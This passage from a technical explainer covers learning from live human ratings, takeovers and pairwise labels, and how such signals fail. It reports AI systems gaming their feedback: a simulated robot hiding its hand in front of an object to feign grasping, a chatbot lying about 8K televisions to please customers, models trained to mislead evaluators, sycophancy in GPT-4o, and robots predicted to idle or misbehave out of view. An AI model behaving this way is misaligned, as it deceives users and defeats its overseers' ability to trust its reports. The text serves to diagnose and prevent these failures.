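Using nearly five times as many rewrite pairs added 14 Elo points, which could be chance. Changing the kind of pair while keeping the number at 277 added 155 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 71% of comparisons. The test used one 8-billion-parameter model and 263 human comparisons, so the exact gap is uncertain.

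A more useful measure is how much the behaviour improves for each hour or dollar spent on labels. A developer can train once on half the labels and once on all of them, then test both versions on the task. If the results are nearly the same, more labels of that kind probably aren't worth collecting.

### When the trainer stops pressing

A budget based on ten minutes of attention assumes that the trainer stays attentive throughout. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues tested this in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) with 561 visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72. Each had up to 15 minutes to train a TAMER learner to play a version of Super Mario. 498 remained after exclusions for reasons such as misunderstanding the instructions. Their feedback increased at first and then fell sharply.

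The fall may have causes other than fatigue. Some people may have been satisfied with the learner or, like the Tetris trainers, may have thought they couldn't improve it further. A developer who wants to measure fatigue could stage the same obvious mistake early and late in a session and compare how often trainers respond.

Silence on any single step is just as ambiguous, since it can mean approval, indifference or absence. TAMER skips the update when the trainer is silent. This is safer than recording silence as zero, which would gradually erase earlier praise, but it discards any information the silence carried.

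Li and colleagues describe an alternative by Loftin and colleagues, whose software accounts for the trainer's feedback strategy and also learns from silence. If a trainer stays silent after 90% of good movements and 30% of bad ones, silence triples the odds that a movement was good. For a trainer who mostly gives praise, silence would suggest that the movement was bad. Neither inference works if the trainer has left the room.

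In the museum software, trainers could mark a break by pressing the space bar, which froze the learner's behaviour and switched feedback off. A continuous pointer needs a similar control, because a pointer left in one place would keep producing ratings after the trainer stopped watching.

Researchers have also tried to keep trainers engaged. Li and colleagues describe how Knox and others made the learner behave worse whenever feedback became less frequent. People responded with more feedback, but the learner performed worse. A real arm that deliberately behaved badly could also break the cup. At the museum, some groups of friends and relatives saw a leaderboard of their learners' scores. They didn't give significantly more feedback, but their learners performed better, especially those of the best trainers.

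Annotators lose concentration too, but this is easier to detect. *PlaylistEval* made 10% of its questions trivially easy and discarded the ratings of anyone who failed one. If a live trainer misses the moment to respond to an action, no one else can give that feedback afterwards.

### Approval from faces and brain signals

If pressing keys is tiring, software might infer approval from the trainer's reactions instead. Li and colleagues filmed their museum trainers and trained a neural network to predict from two seconds of video whether a person had pressed the positive or the negative key. They tested it on people who weren't in the training data.

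| What trainers experienced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66% |
| Told that the software would also use their expressions | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
| Both | 78% |

Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The learner had used only key-presses in the recorded sessions, so Li and colleagues replayed the sessions with the network's predictions in place of the presses. In the first three groups, the learner did only slightly better than with random feedback. In the fourth, it scored about 10, compared with about 20 when it received the correct sign of every press.

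The replay tested the network only on moments when the trainer had pressed a key, so it left out a hard part of the problem, which is telling whether a smile is about the game. Accuracy was also highest when people had a reason to exaggerate their expressions, and exaggerating may be at least as tiring as pressing a key.

Brain signals are harder to exaggerate. When people notice an error, their brains produce a characteristic response called an error-related potential, which scalp electrodes can detect. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used this response to train a simulated Kinova arm to move a can past obstacles. A neural network estimated the probability p that the person had seen an error, and the arm's reward combined 1 − p with rewards for success and penalties for collisions.

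The network was mostly 70–90% accurate, depending on the person. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain signals and 54% with a detailed reward that the researchers had designed by hand. It never succeeded with only the success rewards and collision penalties.

A follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), changed the reward to 0.5 − p, so that a probable error counted against the arm. Success rose from 22% without brain signals to 37% with them weighted at 0.3. At a weight of 0.5, it fell to 14%, and the arm became overcautious, with fewer collisions. The earlier study got its best results at 0.7, so a developer can't just copy the weight from one task to another. Success also varied widely between runs in both studies.

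Both studies replayed recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot in an earlier experiment. Nobody was reacting to the simulated arm, so the results show that a learner can use signals this noisy, but not that a person wearing electrodes could train a robot live.

The network would be harder to use live if the arm rarely made mistakes. Suppose 5% of the arm's movements are bad and the network correctly classifies 80% of both the good and the bad ones. Of every 100 movements, it would flag 4 bad ones and 19 good ones, so only 17% of its alarms would be real. Pressing a key takes the trainer more effort, but it is deliberate feedback.

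### Who can do the work

Training a robot live may require little expertise. Children trained the museum's Mario player, and Zhang and colleagues' 50 trainers had no experience with the tasks, although some did much better than others. The harder requirement is that one person has to watch one robot as it acts.

Pairwise labelling can require much more knowledge than live approval, but it is easy to divide among many people. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions contributed to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, whose labels Wang and colleagues released for others to reuse. Those judging science answers needed a relevant degree, and those judging code needed experience as software engineers. Such specialists can be scarce, and Lambert reports that developers have to book mathematics and coding annotators weeks ahead.

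Recording the arm's attempts lets annotators judge them without being present, but the attempts still require robot time and resets. The developer can send the videos to annotators anywhere, get several opinions on the same movement and return to the recordings later.

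## How each signal can be satisfied without doing the task

A trainer presses + when a movement looks right to her, and an annotator chooses the answer that looks better. Training then makes the robot or model produce more of what they accepted, including any useless movements or false answers.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a person approves of it, and what score the training software gives it. A prediction error occurs when the software gives a high score to an output the person would reject on sight. A judgement error occurs when the person approves of a wrong output. Showing her the output reveals a prediction error, because she rejects it. She will probably repeat a judgement error, so finding it requires evidence that doesn't depend on her, such as a sensor under the cup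 or a hidden set of tests for a program.

Both errors can occur without the robot or the model intending anything. Training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, and behaviour that only looks good can be easier to learn than behaviour that is good.

### Movements that look promising

Suppose the arm swings the cup quickly towards the shelf. Halfway up, the movement looks efficient, so the trainer presses +. But the arm is moving too fast to stop cleanly, and the cup tips over as it touches the shelf. She presses −, which the software assigns only to the last few movements. The + still applies to the swing, so the robot gets better at fast swings that tip the cup over.

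Positive circuits arise because software adds up approval over time. In this case, the trainer has misjudged where a movement leads, so the problem also affects TAMER, which does not add up approval over time.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of misjudgement with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer needed. Otherwise it scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product cost $800 scored 0.8. Buying nothing scored 0.

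Another language model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations. When the model judged conversations as soon as they ended, customers' satisfaction rose steadily during training, but the average value of their purchases fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the model saw how the purchase turned out before judging, satisfaction and value both rose, and the chatbot said that no television had 8K. In a separate study with real people, the chatbot trained on these later judgments also led to better purchases and higher satisfaction.

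These comparisons were of finished conversations, so the fault came from judging before the consequences were visible. A trainer who judges a half-finished lift can't see the consequences yet either, but the argument that she makes the same mistake rests on this similarity, not on a measurement. To test whether she does, a developer can record the attempts and ask her to rate the same movements again after she has seen how each attempt ended. If her rating of a movement drops, she probably overrated it the first time.

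When the person judges later, the learner may influence the result they see, which is the risk MONA was designed to avoid. Liang and colleagues address this by simulating the outcome with a model that never reads the conversation, so the chatbot's claims can't affect the simulation. A weight sensor in the shelf could serve the same purpose for the arm.

### When each takeover is a penalty

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses takeovers as the training signal. A supervisor watches the robot and takes control when she dislikes what it is doing. The step just before the takeover gets a reward of −1, every other step gets 0, and the robot learns to maximise the total. Because it doesn't have to copy the supervisor, the robot can learn to avoid the situations that led to takeovers even if her corrections are clumsy or late.

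With a person supervising, a real robot arm used the method to learn to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. After 20 minutes of training, including resets, it succeeded every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success. In simulation, a hopping robot scored 108 on a scale where the reference expert scores 100, although the software expert that took over scored only about 15.

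The best possible total is 0, and the robot can get it with any behaviour that nobody interrupts. Standing still might be enough, depending on when the supervisor steps in. Luo and colleagues' simulated supervisor usually stepped in when its own action was better than the robot's by more than a threshold, δ. Suppose that a perfect attempt is worth 100 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so waiting one step loses 1 point. If δ is 2, no single wait is bad enough to trigger a takeover, so the robot can wait forever and receive no more penalties than a robot that does the task perfectly.

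Luo and colleagues' theorem allows for this. Their limit on how far the robot can fall short of the best policy includes the term

δε / (1 − γ)

where ε measures how often the robot's action differs from the expert's. For a robot that always waits when the expert would act, ε = 1 and the term is 2 / 0.01 = 200, twice what the whole task is worth.

The reward rule implies that a robot could avoid takeovers by staying idle, but these experiments did not show this happening. In a simulated pen-turning task, takeovers fell as success rose, as a developer would want. If takeovers fall while the number of completed tasks stays flat, the robot has probably learned to avoid interruption. The supervisor can then start taking over when the robot wastes time, or the developer can add a reward for finishing.

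### Fitting one trainer's habits

A robot that learns from takeovers also learns when its supervisor tends to step in. Luo and colleagues replaced their simulated supervisor with one that stepped in at random times, and the average score fell from 78 to 35 on pen-turning and from 104 to 67 on walking. Performance also fell when the supervisor still tried to step in at bad moments but identified them less accurately. A real supervisor who never steps in when the robot's wrist moves jerkily will probably train it to keep moving that way.

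These results show that the outcome depends on the supervisor, just as TAMER's results varied between the best and worst Mountain Car trainers. A robot could also learn a habit unrelated to the task, though these results don't include an example. If a trainer pressed + every time they heard the gripper click shut, whether or not it held the cup, the robot would learn to close its gripper even when there was nothing in it.

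To check whether the robot is winning approval without doing the task, the developer can ask a second person to rate recordings from early and late in training. If only the original trainer's ratings have risen, the robot has adapted to her habits. If both people's ratings have risen but the success rate hasn't, they are making the same mistake in judging the robot. Using several trainers makes the robot less likely to adapt to one person's habits, but the developer should store each trainer's signals separately because people's standards differ and shift.

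### Acting well only in view

The trainer gives no feedback on movements she can't see, and the effect depends on how the software treats her silence. TAMER makes no update, so the arm's movements behind a cupboard door stay untrained. RLIF treats silence as a reward of 0, the highest available, so a clumsy movement behind the door scores as well as a perfect one. If a shortcut leads to a takeover in the open but not behind the door, the robot will learn to take it behind the door. It can learn this without any concept of being watched, because its state includes the position of its hand.

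This failure has been observed in the MONA experiments, where a grid robot blocked a camera with a box, but the overseer there was a program. With a live human trainer, the failure has so far only been predicted from the learning rule.

A second camera can test whether the robot makes more mistakes where the trainer can't see. The developer keeps this camera's footage out of training and uses it only to compare the rate of mistakes inside and outside the trainer's view. If the rate is higher out of view, the developer can give the trainer another angle and mark the steps she couldn't see as unlabelled.

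### The hand in front of the object

The best-known case of a misleading view comes from comparisons of recorded clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. In a flat image, a hand in front of an object can look the same as a hand around it. The evaluators accepted the clips, as the software had correctly predicted, so the error was in their judgement.

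The fault arose because the robot was seen from a single viewpoint. It doesn't depend on people making comparisons, since a trainer watching the same screen live would probably press +, and an annotator asked whether a single clip was good would probably approve it. The robot was simulated, so the fault doesn't require a physical body either. Someone standing beside a real arm can lean over and look, which isn't possible for someone operating it remotely through one camera.

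OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. A developer can check for similar problems by showing the behaviour from the side or making the robot lift the object. OpenAI doesn't report how often the robot did this, so the case shows only that the failure can happen.

### Length and confidence

An annotator with three minutes can't check every fact in a long answer, but she can see that it looks thorough and sounds confident. If she relies on those signs, the reward model learns to score them highly, and the language model learns to produce them without getting the facts right.

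Wen and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 on how poor answers can win human approval. Hosking and colleagues found that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive, and Kabir and colleagues found the same for wordy ones. Singhal and colleagues trained a model on upvotes from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, and it wrote longer answers of lower quality. Readers upvote answers individually, so a preference for length doesn't depend on asking people to choose between two answers.

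In Soumik's 2026 test, most AI judges favoured formatted text more than people did, so replacing human annotators with AI judges can worsen the bias towards formatting.

Developers can test whether a reward model is rewarding style by changing an answer's style and keeping its content. If a developer appends the three paragraphs about bread bins to the starch answer, the score should fall. If it rises, the reward model is rewarding length. Changing "probably" to "certainly" tests whether it rewards confidence. Developers can then remove or rebalance the training pairs in which the longer or more confident answer usually wins, as Meta did for length and emojis.

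### Agreeing with the user

Suppose a user writes, "I keep bread in the fridge because the cold keeps it fresh. That's right, isn't it?" Agreeing would be pleasant but incorrect. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to go along with what the user believes or wants to hear when the user needs a correction.

A common explanation is that annotators prefer answers that agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this on three sets of human comparisons in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader to assess how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The last two columns give the share of preferred answers that were more agreeable minus the share that were less agreeable.

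| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference | Difference on false moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak and often appears where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. But when the user's claim is false, results differ greatly between datasets. Chatbot Arena collects votes from ordinary users, while Community Alignment samples annotators across five countries to capture diverse values.

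A weak preference can have a large effect after training. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a score difference of about 0.355. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.355/0.1), or about 35. If the original model agreed with the user 30% of the time, the ideal trained model would agree 94% of the time. A real model would probably change less, because answers also differ in accuracy and other qualities that people notice.

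Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, looked for amplified sycophancy in public reward models. They added a false belief to factual questions, then had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. On 30–40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. The researchers then generated N answers to each question normally and kept the highest-scoring one. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the rest, so an average over all the questions could hide both changes.

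Pairwise labels aren't the only source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions, from the original base models to the released ones. Base models already shifted towards an answer when the question attributed it to someone, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable stranger. The tendency to give up a correct answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" mostly appeared later in training. Most released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they were least confident in, while the rate for those they were most confident in ranged from 6% to 52%.

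This second behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written answers without anyone comparing them. The Tülu-3 models gave in most after that stage, and later preference training reduced the behaviour. The OLMo-2 models gave in more after every stage.

Yao and colleagues also explain why a common test can mislead. A model changes its answer only if the suggestion shifts it by more than the original answer's lead. A suggestion that closes the gap by 3 on their logarithmic scale changes the answer if the correct answer led by 2, but not if it led by 5. Later training made the leads between two and twenty times as large, so a released model can look more independent than its base model while giving the suggestion just as much weight. An auditor should therefore compare models on questions they answer with equal leads, and should also challenge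 them after they have answered.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. If agreeing answers all score 0.5 more than corrections, a penalty of 0.5 cancels the advantage. They prove that the right penalty keeps sycophancy from rising above its original level while changing the trained model as little as possible. They didn't train a model this way, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy by using a similar penalty to choose the best of several answers. The penalty requires software that reliably detects agreement, and training may teach the model to exploit the software's mistakes.

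### When more optimisation makes things worse

Overoptimisation can start after a period of real improvement, which makes it easy to miss. Suppose 30% of a model's answers agree with a user's false belief. One in ten of those is unusually persuasive and gets the highest score of all, while the others score worse than any correction. Software that picks the best of several answers then behaves as follows:

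| Answers to choose from | Chance that the chosen one agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 64 | 86% |

When the reward model chooses among four answers, it usually rejects the bad ones. With 64, at least one answer is likely to come from the persuasive 3%, and the reward model chooses it. An auditor who tested only the four-answer version would report that the reward model had made the system more honest. Shapira and colleagues prove that the same reversal can occur in training that penalizes departures from the original model, as developers relax the penalty.

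Liang and colleagues' chatbot followed this pattern in training, as customers' satisfaction rose while their purchases got worse. The software judge's approval did rise, so the problem could not be detected from customer satisfaction alone.

A developer can detect overoptimisation by measuring real quality at several strengths of optimisation and finding where it starts to fall. The measurement has to come from outside the reward model. New labels on the high-scoring answers can correct the reward model if people still reject those answers, but if people approve of them too, more labels of the same kind will make the error worse.

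### More convincing but no more correct

Wen and colleagues tested whether training can make judgement errors more common. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then paid people to judge whether the outputs were correct, with more money for correct judgements. The 35 people judging answers had three minutes for each, and the 10 judging programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. In all three experiments, approval rose after training but correctness hardly changed.

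| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general human preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, human judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing statistics and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote. People put in at least as much effort as before. The programming reward involved no comparisons, so the effect isn't limited to pairwise labels.

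Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a re-analysis on ICLR Blogposts. They found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the text. The reward model wasn't given the stories, so it could reward arguments that sounded right but couldn't check them. When they reran the original set-up, the language model chose the same letter for about 98% of the questions, whatever the story.

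Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text. However, when they removed the text again and kept their other changes, the failure didn't return, though the model learned little. Part of the difference must therefore come from the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning.

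Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues reran only the experiment with general preferences and didn't repeat the human study. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short, but didn't retrain the programming model.

The human results still show that people approved more of the trained models' wrong outputs. This is good evidence that a judge without the facts can train a model to be persuasive, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training does so when the judge has the facts. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, and the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

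Developers can look for the same problem by adding questions with known answers to the annotators' work. If annotators approve a growing share of wrong answers from one model version to the next, the model's persuasiveness is increasing faster than its accuracy. Developers should then check that the annotators, the reward model and the language model can all see the source material.

### The GPT-4o update

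In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that thumbs ratings can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

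A thumb rates one finished answer on its own, so this case counts against the idea that flattery comes from asking people to compare. The thumb wasn't given live either. As in Chatbot Arena's comparisons, the person judging the answer had usually written the question. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that this makes sycophancy worse, because people who hold a false belief will tend to prefer answers that repeat it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. Chatbot Arena users strongly preferred agreement on false moral or personal claims, but HH-RLHF workers, who judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves, preferred it only slightly.

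We can't tell from this case how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. It hasn't published a version of the model trained without the thumbs signal. Memory could plausibly have mattered. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training.

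Comparisons didn't reveal the problem either. Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small group of users, and their feedback, which included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, looked good. Its other evaluations generally looked good too, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it. User approval therefore helped both to train the model and to evaluate it.

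### Would better labels, audits or outcome checks be enough?

Some evidence suggests that better labels can help. In Community Alignment, annotators showed almost no preference for agreement and slightly preferred correction on some false claims. In the rerun of Wen and colleagues' experiment, the judge worked much better once it could read the story. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative annotators and data with enough cases where the user is wrong. But better preference labels can't prevent the tendency to give in that appears before any preference training, and annotators can't label consequences they can't foresee.

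Replacing the annotators with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove bias. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from written rules or other models, which needn't inherit people's biases, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the rules can introduce biases too. They trained a small model with rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony, and it agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than models trained with rubrics that played down those values.

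OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o case mainly with audits. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. These changes would probably have stopped the April update. Audits work less well for failures that nobody has thought to test for, and hurried evaluators will make the same judgement errors in an audit. The testers' unease was useful because it didn't depend on an existing test.

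Outcome checks have the strongest evidence. Rewarding true correctness reduced misleading answers, and showing the judge the result of a purchase made the chatbot more honest. However, the check has to cover the whole task. An outcome check that used only the two simplest tests produced programs that passed simple tests. Many tasks have no complete check. A sensor can show that the cup is on the shelf, but not that people nearby were comfortable with how the arm moved, and no sensor can show that advice to a grieving user was kind. For those parts of a task, developers still need people's judgements and a way to test those judgements.

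| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rises but completed tasks don't | The trainer judges before the result is visible, or the robot repeats a praised loop | Ask her to rate recordings after seeing the ending; search for loops | Judge results that the robot can't alter; set γ to 0 if loops are the cause |
| Takeovers fall but completed tasks don't | The robot avoids interruption | Plot takeovers and completions together | Take over when the robot idles; reward completion |
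| Only the original trainer's ratings rise | The robot has fitted her habits | Ask a new person to rate early and late recordings | Use several trainers and store their signals separately |
| More mistakes out of view | The software ignores silence or counts it as success | Measure with a camera that training doesn't use | Add views; leave unseen steps unlabelled |
| The robot seems to hold an object but can't lift it | People judge from one angle | View from the side; make the robot lift the object | Add depth cues or a contact sensor |
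| Padding or a surer tone raises the score | Annotators or AI judges rely on style | Change the style and keep the content | Balance the training pairs for length and tone |
| The model drops correct answers when challenged | Training has favoured agreement | Ask "Are you sure?" and compare models at equal certainty | Add examples where the user is wrong; penalise false agreement |
| Reward rises while real quality falls | Overoptimisation | Measure quality at several strengths of optimisation | Stop earlier; label the new high-scoring outputs |
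| People approve more wrong answers | Judges lack time or facts | Mix in questions with known answers | Give judges the sources; reward checked correctness |
| Ratings look good but expert testers are uneasy | No test covers the behaviour | Turn the testers' examples into a test | Delay the release until the model passes |

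## Using live and pairwise signals together

Live ratings keep up with a robot's changing behaviour, but their scale drifts. Software can reduce the effect of that drift by converting a trainer's recorded ratings into comparisons. If she rated a lift higher than a wrist roll a second later, the software records that she preferred the lift. She does no extra work, and nobody has to rewatch the recordings.

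The main test of this idea reuses the ratings that Zhang and colleagues collected for GUIDE.

### Ten minutes of live ratings

GUIDE trained software agents in three simulated games. In Bowling, the agent chose where to release the ball, and when and which way to steer it. In Find Treasure, it searched a partly visible maze, and in Hide and Seek, it chased an opponent through one. Each of the 50 trainers rated the agent with a mouse pointer for ten minutes.

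At every step, the software added the rating to the game's own reward:

reward = trainer's rating + game reward

The learner then added up these rewards over time with γ = 0.99. At that setting, live approval can lead the learner to repeat praised behaviour endlessly. The maze games limited this risk by subtracting 1 for every step and giving 10 for reaching the target. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) gives the rating scale as −1 to 1, so a loop that earned constant praise could total at most 0.

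A model that imitated the trainer's ratings then replaced her for another ten minutes.

Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with two standard reinforcement learners that received only the game reward, and with an updated Deep TAMER that received only human feedback. When the trainers were the 15 who scored highest on cognitive tests, GUIDE's success rate in the mazes was up to 30% higher than the same learner's without ratings, and up to 50% higher than Deep TAMER's. GUIDE also reached the standard learners' level in half the training time. With all 50 trainers, it still beat Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. All the methods did about equally well in Bowling.

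The gap between GUIDE and Deep TAMER doesn't show that a pointer works better than key-presses, because Deep TAMER also lacked the game reward and didn't plan ahead. It is fairer to compare GUIDE with the same learner without ratings, though part of GUIDE's gain over that learner may have come from better exploration. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE's agents uncovered the treasure maze faster than unaided ones, but the difference disappeared later in training.

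The six cognitive tests covered skills such as reflexes, mentally rotating shapes and recognising a maze from a video. People who scored higher tended to train better agents, and the tests of rotating shapes and fitting them together predicted this best. Zhang and colleagues report that the overall link is statistically significant, but the correlation coefficient they print is outside the possible range of −1 to 1, so the strength of the link is unknown. Two of the three games were mazes, so spatial skill may matter less in other tasks.

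### From ratings to comparisons

Ji and Chen, who also worked on GUIDE, looked for drift in these recorded ratings. They used an image model to map each trainer's clips so that similar ones lay close together, then coloured each clip by its rating. Neighbouring clips often had very different ratings in the maze games, but the pattern was weaker in Bowling. For one trainer, they also took eight clips from each game and matched each with the most similar clip at least 100 time steps away. Even nearly identical clips had received very different ratings.

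This shows that the ratings were inconsistent, but not why. The cause could be changing standards, lapses of attention, or a badly matched feedback delay. A developer could separate these causes by comparing pairs of similar clips taken a few seconds apart with pairs taken several minutes apart. If the ratings are inconsistent only for the pairs taken minutes apart, the trainer's standards have probably changed.

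Pref-GUIDE assumes that a trainer's standards stay roughly constant for five seconds. It converts her ratings as follows:

1. Take ten consecutive readings, which cover five seconds. Each reading belongs to a clip of three images and the agent's actions.
2. Pair every reading with every other one, which gives 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs.
3. In each pair, prefer the clip with the higher rating. If the ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range, record a tie.
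4. Move the window along by one reading and repeat.
5. Fit a reward model for this trainer to all the pairs, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

A window of four readings is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the trainer rates the robot arm twice and is stricter the second time.

| Movement | First rating | Later, stricter rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gripping the cup | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Lifting it | 0.56 | 0.16 |
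| Rolling the wrist | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| Levelling the cup | 0.30 | −0.10 |

On a scale from −1 to 1, ratings less than 0.1 apart count as a tie. Gripping and lifting differ by 0.06, so they tie. Both beat levelling and rolling, and levelling beats rolling. The stricter ratings give the same results for all six pairs. A model fitted to the raw numbers would instead predict 0.30 for gripping, a rating the trainer never gave.

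Converting the 1,200 readings from a ten-minute session produces 1,191 windows and 53,595 labelled pairs. Only 10,755 of these pairs are distinct, because the windows overlap and most pairs of neighbouring readings appear in nine of them. Like reading the pointer more often, repeating these labels adds no new information.

Converting ratings to comparisons also discards their level. Ten readings of −0.8 give 45 ties, the same as ten readings of +0.8. If the arm stands idle for a minute while the trainer holds the pointer near the bottom of the scale, only the windows at the start and end of that minute can show that she disliked it. A developer should therefore keep the original ratings as well as the comparisons.

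### Letting the trainers' models vote

One person's ratings may all be poor, and comparing them with each other doesn't fix that. Ji and Chen therefore added a second stage in which the reward models of all 50 trainers vote on every pair of clips. A model's vote is 0.5 if it scores the two clips almost equally. Otherwise, the vote is 1 if it scores clip A higher and 0 if it scores clip B higher. If 32 models score A higher, 10 score the clips almost equally and 8 score B higher, the label is the average vote, (32 + 5) / 50 = 0.74. A final reward model then learns from these labels.

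The experiment started from GUIDE's agents, saved when the trainers stopped giving feedback. Training then continued for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each maze game, with different reward models. Ji and Chen describe five minutes of human feedback for Bowling, but Zhang and colleagues describe ten.

| Game | One model per trainer vs GUIDE, top 15 trainers | Voting vs GUIDE | Voting vs hand-designed reward | Voting vs one model on pooled data |
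|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | Better | Better | Not tested | Worse |
| Find Treasure | Better | Better | Better | Better |
| Hide and Seek | Better | Better | Better | Better |

Ji and Chen present these results as learning curves without listing success rates, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences. The hand-designed reward used the distance to the target and how much of the maze the agent had explored. Zhang and colleagues had treated a similar reward as an upper limit on what GUIDE could achieve.

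Conversion alone didn't always help. With all 50 trainers, the separate models did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. Ji and Chen blame noisy feedback from the weaker trainers. Losing the rating levels in the conversion may also have contributed, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Ji and Chen then tested the method with parts removed, using feedback from the top 15 trainers. Performance dropped noticeably when they compared ratings across the whole session instead of within short windows, and when they counted every small difference as a preference. The drop without windows is better evidence of drift than the maps of similar clips, because random noise alone would affect distant and neighbouring ratings equally. In the voting stage, recording only which clip won the majority worked less well than keeping the share of votes.

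Voting needs far more human feedback than GUIDE. It used fifty ten-minute sessions, more than eight hours in total, while each GUIDE agent learned from one trainer. The gain over GUIDE therefore comes partly from having more people and partly from the conversion. Pooling is the fairer comparison because it used the same people's feedback, and voting beat it in two of the three games.

These experiments all took place in simulated games, so they don't show that five-second windows suit a physical arm, whose movements may take longer to judge. Conversion began only after the trainers had left, so it didn't change how the agents learned during live feedback.

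### Takeovers as comparisons on a real arm

A takeover gives a cleaner comparison than two ratings a few seconds apart, because the robot's plan and the person's correction start from the same position. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to train a Franka robot arm. When an operator overrode the arm with a SpaceMouse, a 3D mouse, the software stored the operator's action as preferred and the robot's proposal as rejected.

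The arm also learned by ordinary reinforcement learning. An image classifier gave it a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, and training began with a few successful demonstrations. To this, Mo and colleagues added a penalty for each stored pair:

β × (distance from the preferred action − distance from the rejected action)

The distances are measured from the action the robot would choose now, so the penalty falls as the robot moves closer to the operator's choice and away from its own old one. The weight β lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the situation. Its target is

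σ(value of the operator's action − value of the robot's current action)

where σ is the usual S-shaped curve and the values are the learner's own estimates of future reward. If the operator's action is worth 0.8 and the robot's 0.3, the target is 0.62. If the robot has improved and the values are reversed, it falls to 0.38. In situations where nobody has intervened, training pushes β towards 0.

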